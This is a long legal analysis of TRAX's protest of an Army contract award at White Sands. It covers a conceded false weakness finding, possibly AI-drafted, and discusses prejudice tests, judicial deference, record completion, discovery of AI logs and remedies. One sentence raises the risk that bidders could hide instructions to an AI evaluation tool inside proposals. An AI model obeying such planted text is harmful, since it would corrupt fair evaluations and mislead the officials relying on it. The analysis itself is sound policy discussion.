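Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, wants solicitations to disclose whether an agency will use AI and for which tasks. He told Federal News Network that using AI to check compliance is different from using it to evaluate proposals. He also wants agencies to explain how people validated the tool's recommendations. Chvotkin doubts that disclosure would change proposals much and expects agencies to reveal "a little bit, but not a lot."

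Even a short notice would let a company ask questions or object before spending money on a bid. But the agency could later argue that a bidder who saw the notice and said nothing had accepted the tool.

There are reasonable objections to mandatory notices. An agency could put the same vague sentence in every solicitation, and bidders would learn almost nothing from it. A detailed notice might encourage companies to tailor their proposals to the software, or even to hide instructions to it in the text. The requirement could also lead to protests about harmless uses such as spell-checking. Limiting it to tools that summarize proposals, draft findings or suggest ratings would avoid most of those protests, and an agency could name these tasks without revealing its exact instructions to the model.

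A new rule would also run against current policy. The Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* quotes the executive order behind the FAR rewrite, which says the regulation "should only contain provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement." Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports that the officials who maintain the FAR have begun proposing permanent rules to replace the temporary deviations. Supporters of an AI provision could propose it during the public comment periods, but they would have to argue that it is essential. Agencies could adopt the same requirement in their own procedures without waiting for a change to the FAR.

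Records of how evaluators used AI would probably help bidders more than a notice would. Special Operations Command's tool does not save its output, so a losing bidder there might never find out whether AI drafted a weakness finding. A log could record, for each finding, whether a tool drafted it, who checked it and which pages that person read. A log of the 15 mission capability findings at White Sands would fit on a page or two.

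Such a log would also protect the agency. Ira Rushing, an associate at the law firm Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies must now prove that a person "meaningfully reviewed and stood behind" whatever AI produced. With a good log, the Army could have answered TRAX's question quickly.

Logs would expose only a little more of evaluators' private deliberations, because lawyers for protesters already see evaluation records under protective orders. A more serious problem is that a log omits any tool an evaluator chooses not to mention, and strict logging could lead a hurried evaluator to use a chatbot on a personal phone. Requiring each evaluator to sign a statement about AI use would discourage unreported use but could not prevent it.

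The government is meanwhile considering disclosure rules for contractors. M-25-22 tells agencies to consider when a solicitation should require contractors to disclose AI they use to perform the work. In June 2026, GSA released a second draft of a contract clause on the subject. Timm, who represents contractors in bid protests, calls the clause's disclosure requirements costly and complicated, and objects that GSA would not have to disclose its own use of AI tools.

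Treating the two sides differently is partly justified, because the government is the customer and a contractor's AI may handle government data. But bidders also entrust the government with trade secrets. M-25-22 partly protects those secrets by requiring AI contracts to prohibit vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. That should cover a proposal that an evaluator uploads to a tool bought under the memo, but it does not ensure that the tool describes the proposal correctly.

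## Whether the false weakness changed the award

Because the Army has conceded that the weakness was an error, TRAX doesn't have to prove the error again, whether a person or a tool wrote the finding. It must still show competitive prejudice, meaning that the error harmed a real chance of winning. GAO ruled that TRAX had not shown this. The Court of Federal Claims will decide the question for itself, using a somewhat differently worded test.

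### The tests for prejudice

GAO uses two phrases for prejudice, and both appear in its TRAX decision. A protester must show that without the error it would have had "a substantial chance of receiving the award," and GAO will not uphold a protest if there is "no reasonable possibility of prejudice." The second sounds easier for a protester to meet. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Protester Beware* (2026) treats it as the traditional test, which GAO has applied for more than 30 years while resolving doubts in the protester's favor.

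A bidder can show that an error may have changed the award even if its price was higher than the winner's. In a Department of Veterans Affairs competition, the agency wrongly excluded some of a bidder's older contracts from the past performance review. The bidder's price was about $565,000 higher than the winner's, but past performance counted as much as price, and the bidder argued that some of the excluded contracts had exceptional ratings. GAO found a reasonable possibility that the result would have been different without the error, according to Centre Law Group's *GAO Reminds Agencies that "Less Favorable" Doesn't Mean "Ignored"*.

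Crowell & Moring suspects that GAO is becoming stricter. Eight days after ruling against TRAX, GAO denied a protest by Highlight Technologies, even though the agency had violated its own solicitation by adding an undisclosed $2 million a year to every bidder's price. Highlight swore it would have lowered its bid by a specific amount if it had known. GAO wanted "convincing evidence" and faulted the company for not explaining how it had calculated that amount. That dispute was about pricing, so it may not affect how GAO treats a false weakness.

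The court asks whether the bidder had a "substantial chance" of winning without the error. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *System Studies & Simulation, Inc. v. United States* (2021), about an Army contract for helicopter flight training. The trial judge, Margaret Sweeney, had found that the Army acted irrationally in crediting the winner with one strength, a supposed cost saving, but she let the award stand. System Studies argued on appeal that courts should presume that an irrational finding is harmful. The Federal Circuit disagreed, 2-1, and held that the losing bidder must prove harm even when the agency has acted irrationally.

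The error was harmless in that case because the strength was only about money, and the selecting official had not counted any saving when she compared prices. Sweeney explained in the Court of Federal Claims' *System Studies and Simulation, Inc. v. USA* (2021) that she "likely would have reached a different conclusion" about a strength based on the quality of the service, because a judge can't tell how much an agency valued each such strength. The Federal Circuit was more cautious, saying she had indicated that losing such a strength might have required a new analysis.

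This distinction helps TRAX because the false weakness was about quality. But the weakness counted against the loser, while Sweeney was discussing credit given to the winner, and an official is more likely to cite that credit as a reason for paying more.

The Federal Circuit used the "substantial chance" wording again in May 2026, in *Smith v. United States* (2026), when deciding whether a bidder was entitled to sue. Trial judges vary the phrase. The standard in the Court of Federal Claims' *Golden IT, LLC v. United States* (2025) is a "not-insubstantial chance of a different outcome," and Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract* reports a ruling based on "a greater than an insubstantial chance." Logically, both phrases should mean the same as "substantial," but they read like a lower standard. Other judges are stricter. Pillsbury describes a case in which the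 court corrected a company, National Energy, for arguing that it only had to show its chances would have improved.

TRAX's complaint, as quoted by Washington Technology, claims "a reasonable possibility" that the Army might have chosen differently without the weakness. That is GAO's language, and a bidder could meet that standard without having had the substantial chance of winning that the court requires. The *Golden IT* opinion quotes the Federal Circuit as saying that a "mere possibility of harm" is not enough. The complaint may use the court's phrase elsewhere, but the judge will apply the court's test either way.

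### How GAO concluded that the error was harmless

GAO relied mainly on the selecting official's written explanation. He listed the weakness among the other findings when he compared the two bids, but when he explained why Southwest Range's bid was better, he discussed that bid's strengths and did not mention TRAX's weakness. GAO added that the weakness fell under continuity of operations, the less important subfactor. It concluded that he had not relied on the weakness, so correcting it would not change his reasons.

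In the White Sands decision, the official didn't single out the weakness. That is good evidence that he thought it was minor, since he was supposed to record his reasons. In the Tampa intelligence competition, by contrast, the official had cited a false finding as a reason for having less confidence in the bidder. But the White Sands omission isn't conclusive, because the weakness was still part of the comparison. On the same page where he found a meaningful difference between the bids, the official compared Southwest Range's three significant strengths for continuity with TRAX's "two strengths and one weakness."

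GAO supported its ruling with an earlier case, *CACI Inc. Federal* (2020), in which the official also had not relied on the disputed weaknesses. But the gap between the bids was much wider in that case. The winner had one significant strength and 16 strengths, while the protester had six strengths and two weaknesses. Without the weaknesses, the winner would still have led by 17 favorable findings to six, compared with nine to five at White Sands. The earlier case supports looking at what the official relied on, but it doesn't show that an error is equally unlikely to change the award when the lead is narrower.

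GAO's point about the less important subfactor also applies to the winner, because three of Southwest Range's five significant strengths were for continuity. If that subfactor's low weight makes TRAX's weakness less important, it also makes those strengths less important. In management and staffing, Southwest Range led by one significant strength and two ordinary ones.

### Whether the lead was worth $29.4 million

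TRAX argues that without the weakness, the Army would pay the same premium for Southwest Range's bid but get a smaller advantage in quality, and that at some point the better bid stops being worth the extra money. The premium was 6.5 percent of Southwest Range's bid, the figure GAO gives, or 7.0 percent of TRAX's. That is about $5.3 million a year over the full five and a half years.

Whether correcting the weakness would have taken the Army past that point depends on how close the decision was. The official must have thought Southwest Range's advantages were worth at least $29.4 million. Suppose he would have paid up to $40 million for them. Correcting the weakness would then have changed his choice only if it reduced that value by more than $10.6 million. If his limit was $31 million, a reduction of $2 million would have been enough. Both limits are hypothetical, and the published parts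 of his decision don't include the real one.

Agencies have wide discretion to accept or refuse a price premium, so its size doesn't show whether the false weakness changed the award either. In the Highlight case, GAO let an agency turn down a better-rated bid that cost 26 percent more. In the test-center competition, it let the Army pay TRAX a premium of about 7.7 percent. An official could reasonably have chosen either company at White Sands, so TRAX had a credible bid, but it might have lost even without this weakness.

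TRAX would also have to stay ahead of the third bidder. GAO published nothing about that company's ratings or price, and its decision mentions no Army argument that the third bid was better than TRAX's.

### Three possible corrections

The table uses the published findings to test how much each correction would change the comparison. Each pair lists Southwest Range's findings first. The last column divides the premium by Southwest Range's lead in significant strengths. This ratio is only a rough guide, because some strengths are worth far more than others.

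| Correction | Management and staffing | Continuity of operations | Premium per extra significant strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths vs. 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 3 significant strengths vs. 2 strengths, 1 weakness | $7.3 million |
| Remove the weakness | No change | 3 significant strengths vs. 2 strengths | $7.3 million |
| Also raise TRAX's continuity rating to blue | No change | Same findings, both rated blue | $7.3 million |
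| Also remove one of Southwest Range's significant strengths for management | 1 significant strength, 4 strengths vs. 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Same as above | $9.8 million |
| Also remove the other one | 4 strengths vs. 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Same as above | $14.7 million |

Removing only the weakness does little to undermine the case for the award. Each company has four ordinary strengths, Southwest Range still leads five to one in significant strengths, and every reason the official gave for his choice still holds.

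TRAX would need evidence that the weakness influenced him more than his explanation suggests, such as a briefing that presented it as a reason to pay the premium. Even such evidence might not be enough. In the helicopter case, the losing bidders found emails in which Army staff speculated that the disputed saving could offset the winner's higher price, but Sweeney gave the emails little weight because the official's final explanation never mentioned the idea.

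The Army would also have trouble using new testimony. In the same case, it submitted a declaration in which the selecting official said she would have chosen the same company even without the disputed strength. Sweeney refused to consider the declaration because the official had written it during the litigation.

**Raising TRAX's continuity rating** from Good to Outstanding would help it a little more. The two companies would then have identical ratings on every factor and subfactor, and the official would have to justify the whole premium using the findings behind those ratings. But he had already done much of that when he examined the findings behind the matching blue ratings for mission capability. GAO's rule, repeated in the Highlight decision, is that such ratings "serve only as guides."

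TRAX also might not get the higher rating. Removing a weakness could improve a rating, but every blue subfactor rating on these two bids came with at least one significant strength, and TRAX had none for continuity. The best evidence would be the board's written explanation of the Good rating. The rating should change if the board chose Good because of the supposed mirroring plan, but not if it simply thought TRAX's transition plan was solid and unexceptional. GAO's decision does not discuss whether the false weakness lowered the rating.

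**Removing some of Southwest Range's strengths** would make the tradeoff harder to justify. If the company lost one of its two significant strengths for management and staffing, the more important subfactor, each bidder would have one, and Southwest Range would lead there by only two ordinary strengths. If it lost both, only TRAX would have a significant strength there. The Army would then be paying $29.4 million largely for an advantage in continuity, the less important half of mission capability. By Sweeney's reasoning, losing even one strength about quality would probably require a new tradeoff.

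This is also the hardest correction to prove. Southwest Range received two significant strengths for management and staffing, one for keeping the existing workforce and one for its short chain of command. GAO compared both findings with the proposals and upheld them. TRAX would have to persuade the judge that GAO misread the proposals or that the Army treated the two companies unequally. Proving that an AI tool drafted the findings would not by itself show that they were inaccurate, though TRAX could still argue that the Army had not exercised its own judgment.

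Southwest Range's two other significant strengths for continuity, which GAO's decision does not discuss individually, would be easier to challenge but would matter less. If both were false, the company would still lead TRAX by two significant strengths to one for management, and would have one significant strength for continuity against TRAX's two ordinary ones. The official might still pay the premium, but he would need to explain why a much smaller lead was worth the same money.

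Whichever correction TRAX argues for, it should explain in detail how the comparison would change. Golden IT lost partly because it did not provide that detail. The Environmental Protection Agency had marked the company down because its proposed manager lacked experience, and the solicitation asked for ten years of a particular kind. The agency's lawyers and rival companies calculated the manager's experience in several ways, and the most generous result was nine years and eight months. Golden IT offered no calculation of its own, so the judge found no prejudice even assuming the agency had explained its finding badly.

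### Whether one false finding discredits the others

TRAX's case would be stronger if the false weakness were a reason to distrust the board's whole report. The company says the selecting official took his findings from that report, according to Federal News Network. Nobody caught the false weakness before the award, though it was easy to disprove. The same people reviewed the other findings, so it is reasonable to wonder how carefully they checked those. If a single tool drafted all the findings, there is more reason for concern, because any errors could have a common cause.

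The published evidence gives this suspicion limited support. GAO discussed four of the 15 mission capability findings individually. One was false, and the other three matched the proposals. TRAX chose which findings to challenge and presumably picked the ones that looked most doubtful, so the three that matched are more reassuring than they would be if the findings had been picked at random.

Courts usually judge errors one at a time. Sweeney wrote that a mistake about a single strength does not automatically show that the award lacked a rational basis. She contrasted the helicopter case with one in which the court readily found prejudice, where "many, if not most" of the ratings were irrational and the official had also used the wrong weights. A bidder can therefore overturn a whole evaluation by proving many errors, but cannot rely on the judge to infer them from one.

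In two recent Army cases, judges ruled against the Army where the evaluations had broader defects. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that in January the court blocked an order from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command because the technical evaluation was too poorly explained for a judge to review. *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026) covers what appears to be the same case and reports that the judge found a "substantial chance" that the protester would have won the $10.9 million order under a proper evaluation. In the other case, a judge threw out an Army Corps of Engineers award for a lock and dam project in Oklahoma, and Law360's *Feds Ordered To Revisit Lock-And-Dam Contract Award* reports that uneven evaluation of the proposals may have decided the winner.

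Judging errors separately is practical because large evaluations often contain a mistake, and few awards would survive if one mistake discredited the rest. Sweeney also pointed to the cost of repeating an evaluation and to Congress's instruction that the court consider national defense and the need to resolve protests quickly.

The drawback is that a careless agency benefits when a bidder can't find the other mistakes. That is a serious problem if the evidence is in drafts or AI logs that only the agency has. It is less serious for checking whether Southwest Range's strengths are accurate, because TRAX's lawyers had access to the winning proposal at GAO and quoted from it. They can compare each disputed strength with that proposal without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the finding.

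## How the court reviews the award and where the suit stands

The latest public reports on TRAX's suit date from August 2026 and treat it as undecided. They give no judge or case number and mention no motion or order. Smalley wrote that month about what would follow "if the protester prevails in court." By early December the suit was a little over four months old, which is about how long the court takes to decide many bid protests.

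The court could have ruled without the public having seen the decision. Bid protest opinions discuss confidential proposals, so judges often file them under seal and publish them after the parties have proposed redactions. In a dispute over a $4.3 billion Air Force maintenance contract, the court announced its decision on January 30, 2026, but did not release the opinion until February 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *V2X Aerospace's $4 Billion Air Force Bid Satisfied Price Rules* (2026). In the *Minburn* case, about the Navy's purchase of Microsoft products, Senior Judge Loren Smith filed an unredacted opinion on August 17, 2026, and the parties later agreed that nothing needed to be removed.

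Southwest Range has been free to work since GAO denied TRAX's protest in May. The contract's listed start date was July 18, days before TRAX sued. In late June, HigherGov listed a funded backlog of $58.5 million, which normally means money the Army has committed but not yet paid. The Army had obligated about $3.1 million at the award. If the Army kept to its schedule, the three-month phase-in ended in mid-October and Southwest Range is now doing all the work under the new contract.

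### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

Congress directed the court to use the standard in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how judges review federal agencies. Under that standard, a judge may set aside a decision that is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. A bidder must show either that the agency's decision had no rational basis or that the agency broke a procurement rule, and must also prove competitive prejudice.

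A decision has a rational basis if the agency considered the relevant facts and explained how they support its choice. An explanation that contradicts the evidence fails this test. The false weakness would fail it on its own, but the award might still pass because the selecting official gave other reasons for it.

Agencies usually meet this standard. In April 2026, Judge Stephen Schwartz accepted the Marine Corps' reasons for canceling a logistics purchase worth more than $100 million. Bloomberg Tax reported in *Marine Corps' Logistics Cancellation Was Rational, Court Says* (2026) that the Marine Corps only had to clear a "low bar." In the Air Force case, Kaplan, the judge in TRAX's 2019 suit, upheld the finding that the winner's price of $4.3 billion was reasonable, even though a rival had offered to do the work for $3.5 billion.

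Judges give agencies this leeway partly because agencies know the work better. An engineer who has run missile tests can tell whether a staffing plan will delay them, but a judge usually can't. The agency also has to work with the contractor it picks. If judges rescored bids, nearly every losing company would have a reason to sue for a second opinion. But expertise justifies this leeway only if an expert assessed the bids, and TRAX's case relies on that condition.

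Even under deferential review, an agency's lawyers cannot supply missing reasons after the decision. In *Govcio, LLC v. United States*, the IRS had awarded a temporary contract without competition for scanning tax filings and correspondence, relying on an executive order about eliminating paper checks. The court considered only the justifications in the administrative record, and none explained how the order had created an urgent need. The same rule would apply if the White Sands file doesn't explain why a feature of Southwest Range's bid deserved a significant strength.

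### Whether judges owe deference to an AI draft

TRAX argues that the court defers to the judgment of officials but need not defer to an algorithm. No judge appears to have ruled on this argument in a bid protest, so the best guide is how courts treat work that one person drafts and another signs.

The Army could reply that authorship doesn't matter because the judge can compare the board's findings with the proposal. If the board praised Southwest Range for a short chain of command and the company's organizational chart shows one, the praise has a rational basis whether a person or a program wrote it. Likewise, a selecting official who adopts the board's report would need accurate findings but wouldn't need to know who drafted them. On this view, the court would reject the false weakness but uphold the three strengths that GAO checked against the proposal.

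But a proposal can confirm only the facts in a finding. The chart shows who reports to whom, but it is a matter of opinion whether the benefit is large enough for a significant strength or only an ordinary one. Much of the difference between the two White Sands bids lay in those labels, and a judge relies most on the evaluators' expertise when reviewing them.

The Army could also argue that a person makes a draft their own by reviewing and accepting it, a principle much of government depends on. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about the Secretary of Agriculture's order on stockyard charges, the Supreme Court held that the deciding official must consider the evidence but that subordinates may sift and analyze it first. An evaluator who checks an AI draft against the proposal, corrects it and signs it has exercised judgment in this sense. So has a selecting official who reads a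 board's report and weighs the findings.

The White Sands official seems to have done at least that much. Judging from GAO's page citations, his comparison of the two bids and his reasons for paying more fill about six pages. TRAX's phrase "simply adopted" is a little unfair to him, even if every finding came from the board. The weak point is the evaluators' work. If an evaluator accepted a tool's finding without opening the proposal, the signature is evidence only that the evaluator approved the finding.

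TRAX needs the court to hold that judges owe deference to a judgment only if a person actually made it. If the board had passed along a tool's list of strengths without reading Southwest Range's bid, the selecting official would have weighed opinions that no evaluator held. However carefully he compared them, he could have fixed that only by going back to the proposals himself. At least one military buyer, Special Operations Command, seems to accept that it matters who makes the judgment, since it has promised to leave final judgments to its own people.

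It is hard to say how much human judgment is enough. Evaluators skimmed proposals before they had chatbots, and judges have generally declined to ask how hard officials thought. The stockyard dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the evidence. The Court said that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. Courts would need a reason to examine evaluators who use AI more closely than those who read carelessly. TRAX could answer that a court can use a log or a sworn statement to establish whether any person assessed a strength, without asking how well that person thought.

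A judge may not need to settle any of this. But if TRAX can't show that the weakness deprived it of a real chance at the contract, or that the strengths were wrong, its main remaining argument is the one about judgment. Relying on that argument is risky, since the court would have to adopt a new legal rule because of AI use that nobody has proved.

### What goes into the court's file

To make the argument, TRAX has to learn how the board worked. Judges presume that officials did their jobs properly, and a bidder has to produce evidence to overcome this "presumption of regularity." The presumption also covers the agency's word that the record it files is complete. The law is therefore less favorable to bidders than Rushing, the Tully Rinckey lawyer, suggested in telling Federal News Network that an evaluation will "automatically" look arbitrary if the agency doesn't document human review of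 AI output well.

The agency assembles the administrative record. An appendix to the court's rules lists the core documents that may belong in it, including the evaluation plan, the bids, the evaluations and supporting documents, and the record of any earlier protest. The protest record could help TRAX. Wheeler (2009), in *Bannum, Inc. v. USA*, granted a bidder's request to add documents from a GAO protest. If TRAX asked about AI in its GAO filings and the Army declined to answer, the judge should be able to read that exchange.

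A bidder that thinks something is missing can ask the judge to complete the record by adding material that the agency had before it but left out. In the 2010 *Acrow* case, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims gave the example of documents that a contracting officer considered but that were omitted "due to error or oversight." The bidder can also ask to supplement the record with outside evidence, such as new testimony. The court treated these as separate requests in *Joint Venture of Comint Systems Corporation and EyeIT.com, Inc. v. United States* (2011). Outside evidence has to pass a stricter test, so bidders have reason to frame their requests as completion.

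Requests to complete a record are fairly ordinary. In *Westwind Partners LLP et al. v. The United States* (2025), bidders asked for the evaluations of their software proposals, which the record lacked though it contained those of their other proposals. In the 2024 *CAN Softtech* case, a contractor accused the government of withholding evidence and won part of its motion. In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims case *ARKRAY USA, Inc. v. The United States* (2014), a maker of glucose monitors also won part of what it asked for.

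The stricter test for outside evidence comes from *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States*. A trial judge had set aside the Army's award of a military health care contract to Lockheed Martin after letting the losing bidder add material to the record. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2009, holding that a judge must first decide whether the existing record is good enough and may add outside evidence only if leaving it out would "frustrate effective judicial review."

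Questioning officials is harder still, but the Federal Circuit allowed it in *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States* (2001). The Navy had hired a group of companies to run services at a base in Sicily, and evidence linked the group to a businessman accused of bid rigging. The contracting officer had found the group trustworthy without explaining why. The court said officials don't normally have to explain such a finding, but evidence already in the record had raised enough doubt to overcome the presumption of regularity. It allowed a short deposition about what information the officer had and the basis for his decision, but not about his mental processes.

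### Whether discovery will expose the Army's AI use

Rushing expects that if TRAX survives a motion to dismiss, "discovery will be where a lot of the news will come from." In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff who survives that motion normally gets discovery, meaning it can demand documents and testimony from the other side. In a bid protest, though, the agency files its record near the start and the two sides argue from it. A bidder that wants more has to persuade the judge separately, under *Axiom*. Rushing adds that courts elsewhere are treating AI material as discoverable, but those courts are presumably applying the broader rules of ordinary lawsuits.

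Recent rulings also suggest that the prediction is too confident. In a dispute over a military health care contract worth more than $65 billion, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2023) denied Health Net's motions for discovery and for additions to the record. Pillsbury's *Agency Can Take Offeror at Its Word* describes a November 2025 ruling on an Energy Department contract in New Mexico. The winner had proposed its chief operating officer as full-time on-site manager, though the officer was based in Virginia and already managed two other contracts. The losing bidder called this a misrepresentation, but the judge disagreed and refused discovery.

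Bidders have done better when they alleged bad faith or bias. In one such case, Judge Williams ordered the government to add 30 documents to the record, then reconsidered part of that order in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Defendant's and Intervenor's Motions for Reconsideration*. TRAX would probably need new facts to use this route, because it withdrew its claim at GAO that the board's chair was biased, and using an AI tool is not bad faith in itself.

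Judges can also fault the government for an incomplete record. Crowell's *COFC: Strictly Scrutinizing the Completeness of the Government's Administrative Record* describes a 2021 case in which the court sanctioned the government for "piecemeal and improper handling" of the record, and an appeal followed. In another case, about a Defense Information Systems Agency cancellation, the court warned that a lack of further documents might cast doubt on the agency's reasons. If the Army files the board's final report without the worksheets behind it, TRAX could make the same argument.

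TRAX's position is stronger than that of a bidder with only a suspicion. As in *Impresa*, the record contains something that needs explaining, here a conceded false finding about what TRAX proposed. But in *Impresa* the unexplained decision was the one in dispute. The Army no longer defends the weakness, and it can argue that the mistake was harmless, so the judge doesn't need to know how it arose. It can also argue that review is effective without more evidence, because the judge has both bids and can check Southwest Range's strengths directly.

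TRAX's best answer is that the judge can't decide how much to defer to a strength without knowing whether a person assessed it. Its request for AI evidence therefore depends on the judge accepting that authorship matters. A judge who is unsure might order something small, such as a sworn statement on whether board members used AI and for which findings. The Army has already answered this question for the selecting official, so answering it for the board would take little time.

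### Prompts, drafts and logs

If evaluators did use AI, the judge would have to decide which prompts, outputs and logs belong in the record. The case is strongest for text that evaluators read. An evaluator who relied on a tool's summary of TRAX's bid considered that summary, so it fits the *Acrow* description of material an agency considered but left out of the record. A prompt telling the tool to list weaknesses resembles the written instructions that human evaluators receive. A usage log is harder to include because nobody weighed it when choosing a contractor, so the judge would more likely treat it as outside evidence, subject to *Axiom*.

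The Army would probably object that drafts reveal how officials were thinking. Under the deliberative process privilege, the government can withhold documents containing officials' opinions from before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly to each other. Judges have disagreed about whether evaluators' individual notes and early drafts belong in a bid protest record. The government can argue that a board's consensus report replaces the notes and drafts, and that the selecting official saw only the report.

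This privilege is a poor fit for much AI output. Disclosure won't make a language model's drafts less frank, and a passage that the tool retrieved from TRAX's proposal is TRAX's own writing. But if an evaluator asked the tool for more reasons to doubt TRAX's transition plan, that prompt would reveal the evaluator's opinion, and later edits to the draft might too. The privilege generally doesn't protect plain facts, such as which tool an evaluator used and when. A judge can read disputed material privately or restrict it to the parties' lawyers under a protective order.

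None of this helps if the material no longer exists. The Army had to preserve relevant files once it could expect a dispute, which was no later than TRAX's protest to GAO. If a tool deleted its drafts during the evaluation in 2025, they were gone before that duty began, and the evaluators' memories would be the main evidence left.

### Why GAO never ruled on Salient's allegation

Salient CRGT could have tested some of these questions in its protest over the background investigation system, but GAO disposed of its AI allegation in a footnote in January 2026. Salient had included the claim in a long list of objections to how the agency scored its bid, rather than presenting AI use as a separate ground of protest. The agency responded that people had done the work. Salient did not address that response in its next filing, so under GAO's rules it had abandoned the claim.

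A response might not have saved the protest. The evaluators had low confidence in Salient's technical approach and case study, and high confidence in those of the winner, Omni. Salient also bid $550 million, about $78 million more than Omni. GAO assumed for the sake of argument that Salient deserved the highest rating on both the technical approach and the case study. It still found no substantial chance of an award, because the selecting official had already declined to pay more for another bidder with ratings equal to Omni's. The protest would therefore have failed GAO's test for prejudice even with proof that a tool had invented every criticism of Salient.

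TRAX has an easier case because it was the lower bidder. It also openly names the suspected hallucination in its complaint and says it has received no denial about the board that it would need to rebut.

### What the judge can order

The judge could dismiss the suit without examining the evaluation, for example if TRAX had no right to sue. That seems unlikely, since TRAX had an outstanding rating for mission capability and a lower price than the winner. The Army is more likely to win on the administrative record, through a ruling that the error was harmless and the other findings were rational. That ruling might not settle whether the board used AI.

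If the file doesn't explain a finding well enough to review, the judge can return the matter to the Army for an explanation and keep the case open. TRAX says the Army never explained how the mistake occurred, so such an order would address one of its main complaints. It would also give the Army a chance to repair its record. If the Army gave a reason that wasn't in the original documents, TRAX would probably argue that the Army had invented it for the lawsuit.

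TRAX wants a new evaluation and a new award decision. Judges don't normally award the contract to the protester, but they can require an agency to redo all of its work or only the faulty part. For example, the court told the Air Force to repeat its price analysis in a worldwide construction purchase, Law360 reported. A narrow order at White Sands might require the Army to redo only its findings on continuity of operations, then make a new tradeoff if those findings changed. TRAX would gain more from an order that people reassess all 15 mission capability findings.

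A second evaluation can still produce the same winner. After Salient first protested, in June 2025, the agency evaluated both bids again and chose Omni again. The Army could also reevaluate the White Sands bids voluntarily while the suit is pending, which would probably end the dispute over the old evaluation before anyone learned how the false weakness arose. But voluntary corrections can start new disputes. In June 2026, Smith let a company keep suing over the Army's decision to cancel a $66 million testing contract and amend the solicitation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mitchell Consulting Can Protest Army's Testing Procurement Tweak* (2026).

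An injunction would stop the Army from going ahead with the contract. Before granting one, the judge would consider whether TRAX had proved its case and whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair without an injunction. The judge would then weigh that harm against the disruption to the Army and Southwest Range, and consider the public interest. *Gemini Tech Nabs Win In Challenge To Army Contract* (Lyskawa, 2025) reports that a judge blocked the Army from proceeding with an award decision for logistics support at an Alabama base. The Army had broken the law by opening discussions with all the bidders.

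Stopping a contractor already at work usually causes more disruption than blocking an award decision. But Southwest Range also ran the services at White Sands under the old contract, so the judge could let it continue under a temporary arrangement while the Army reevaluated the bids. Testing would not have to stop.

The press reports say TRAX asked for a new evaluation but don't mention an injunction. If TRAX doesn't seek an injunction, it could end up like Noblis, which proved an error but could not stop the Navy's contract. The only money the court can award a wronged bidder is the cost of preparing its bid, which would be a small fraction of a $450 million contract.
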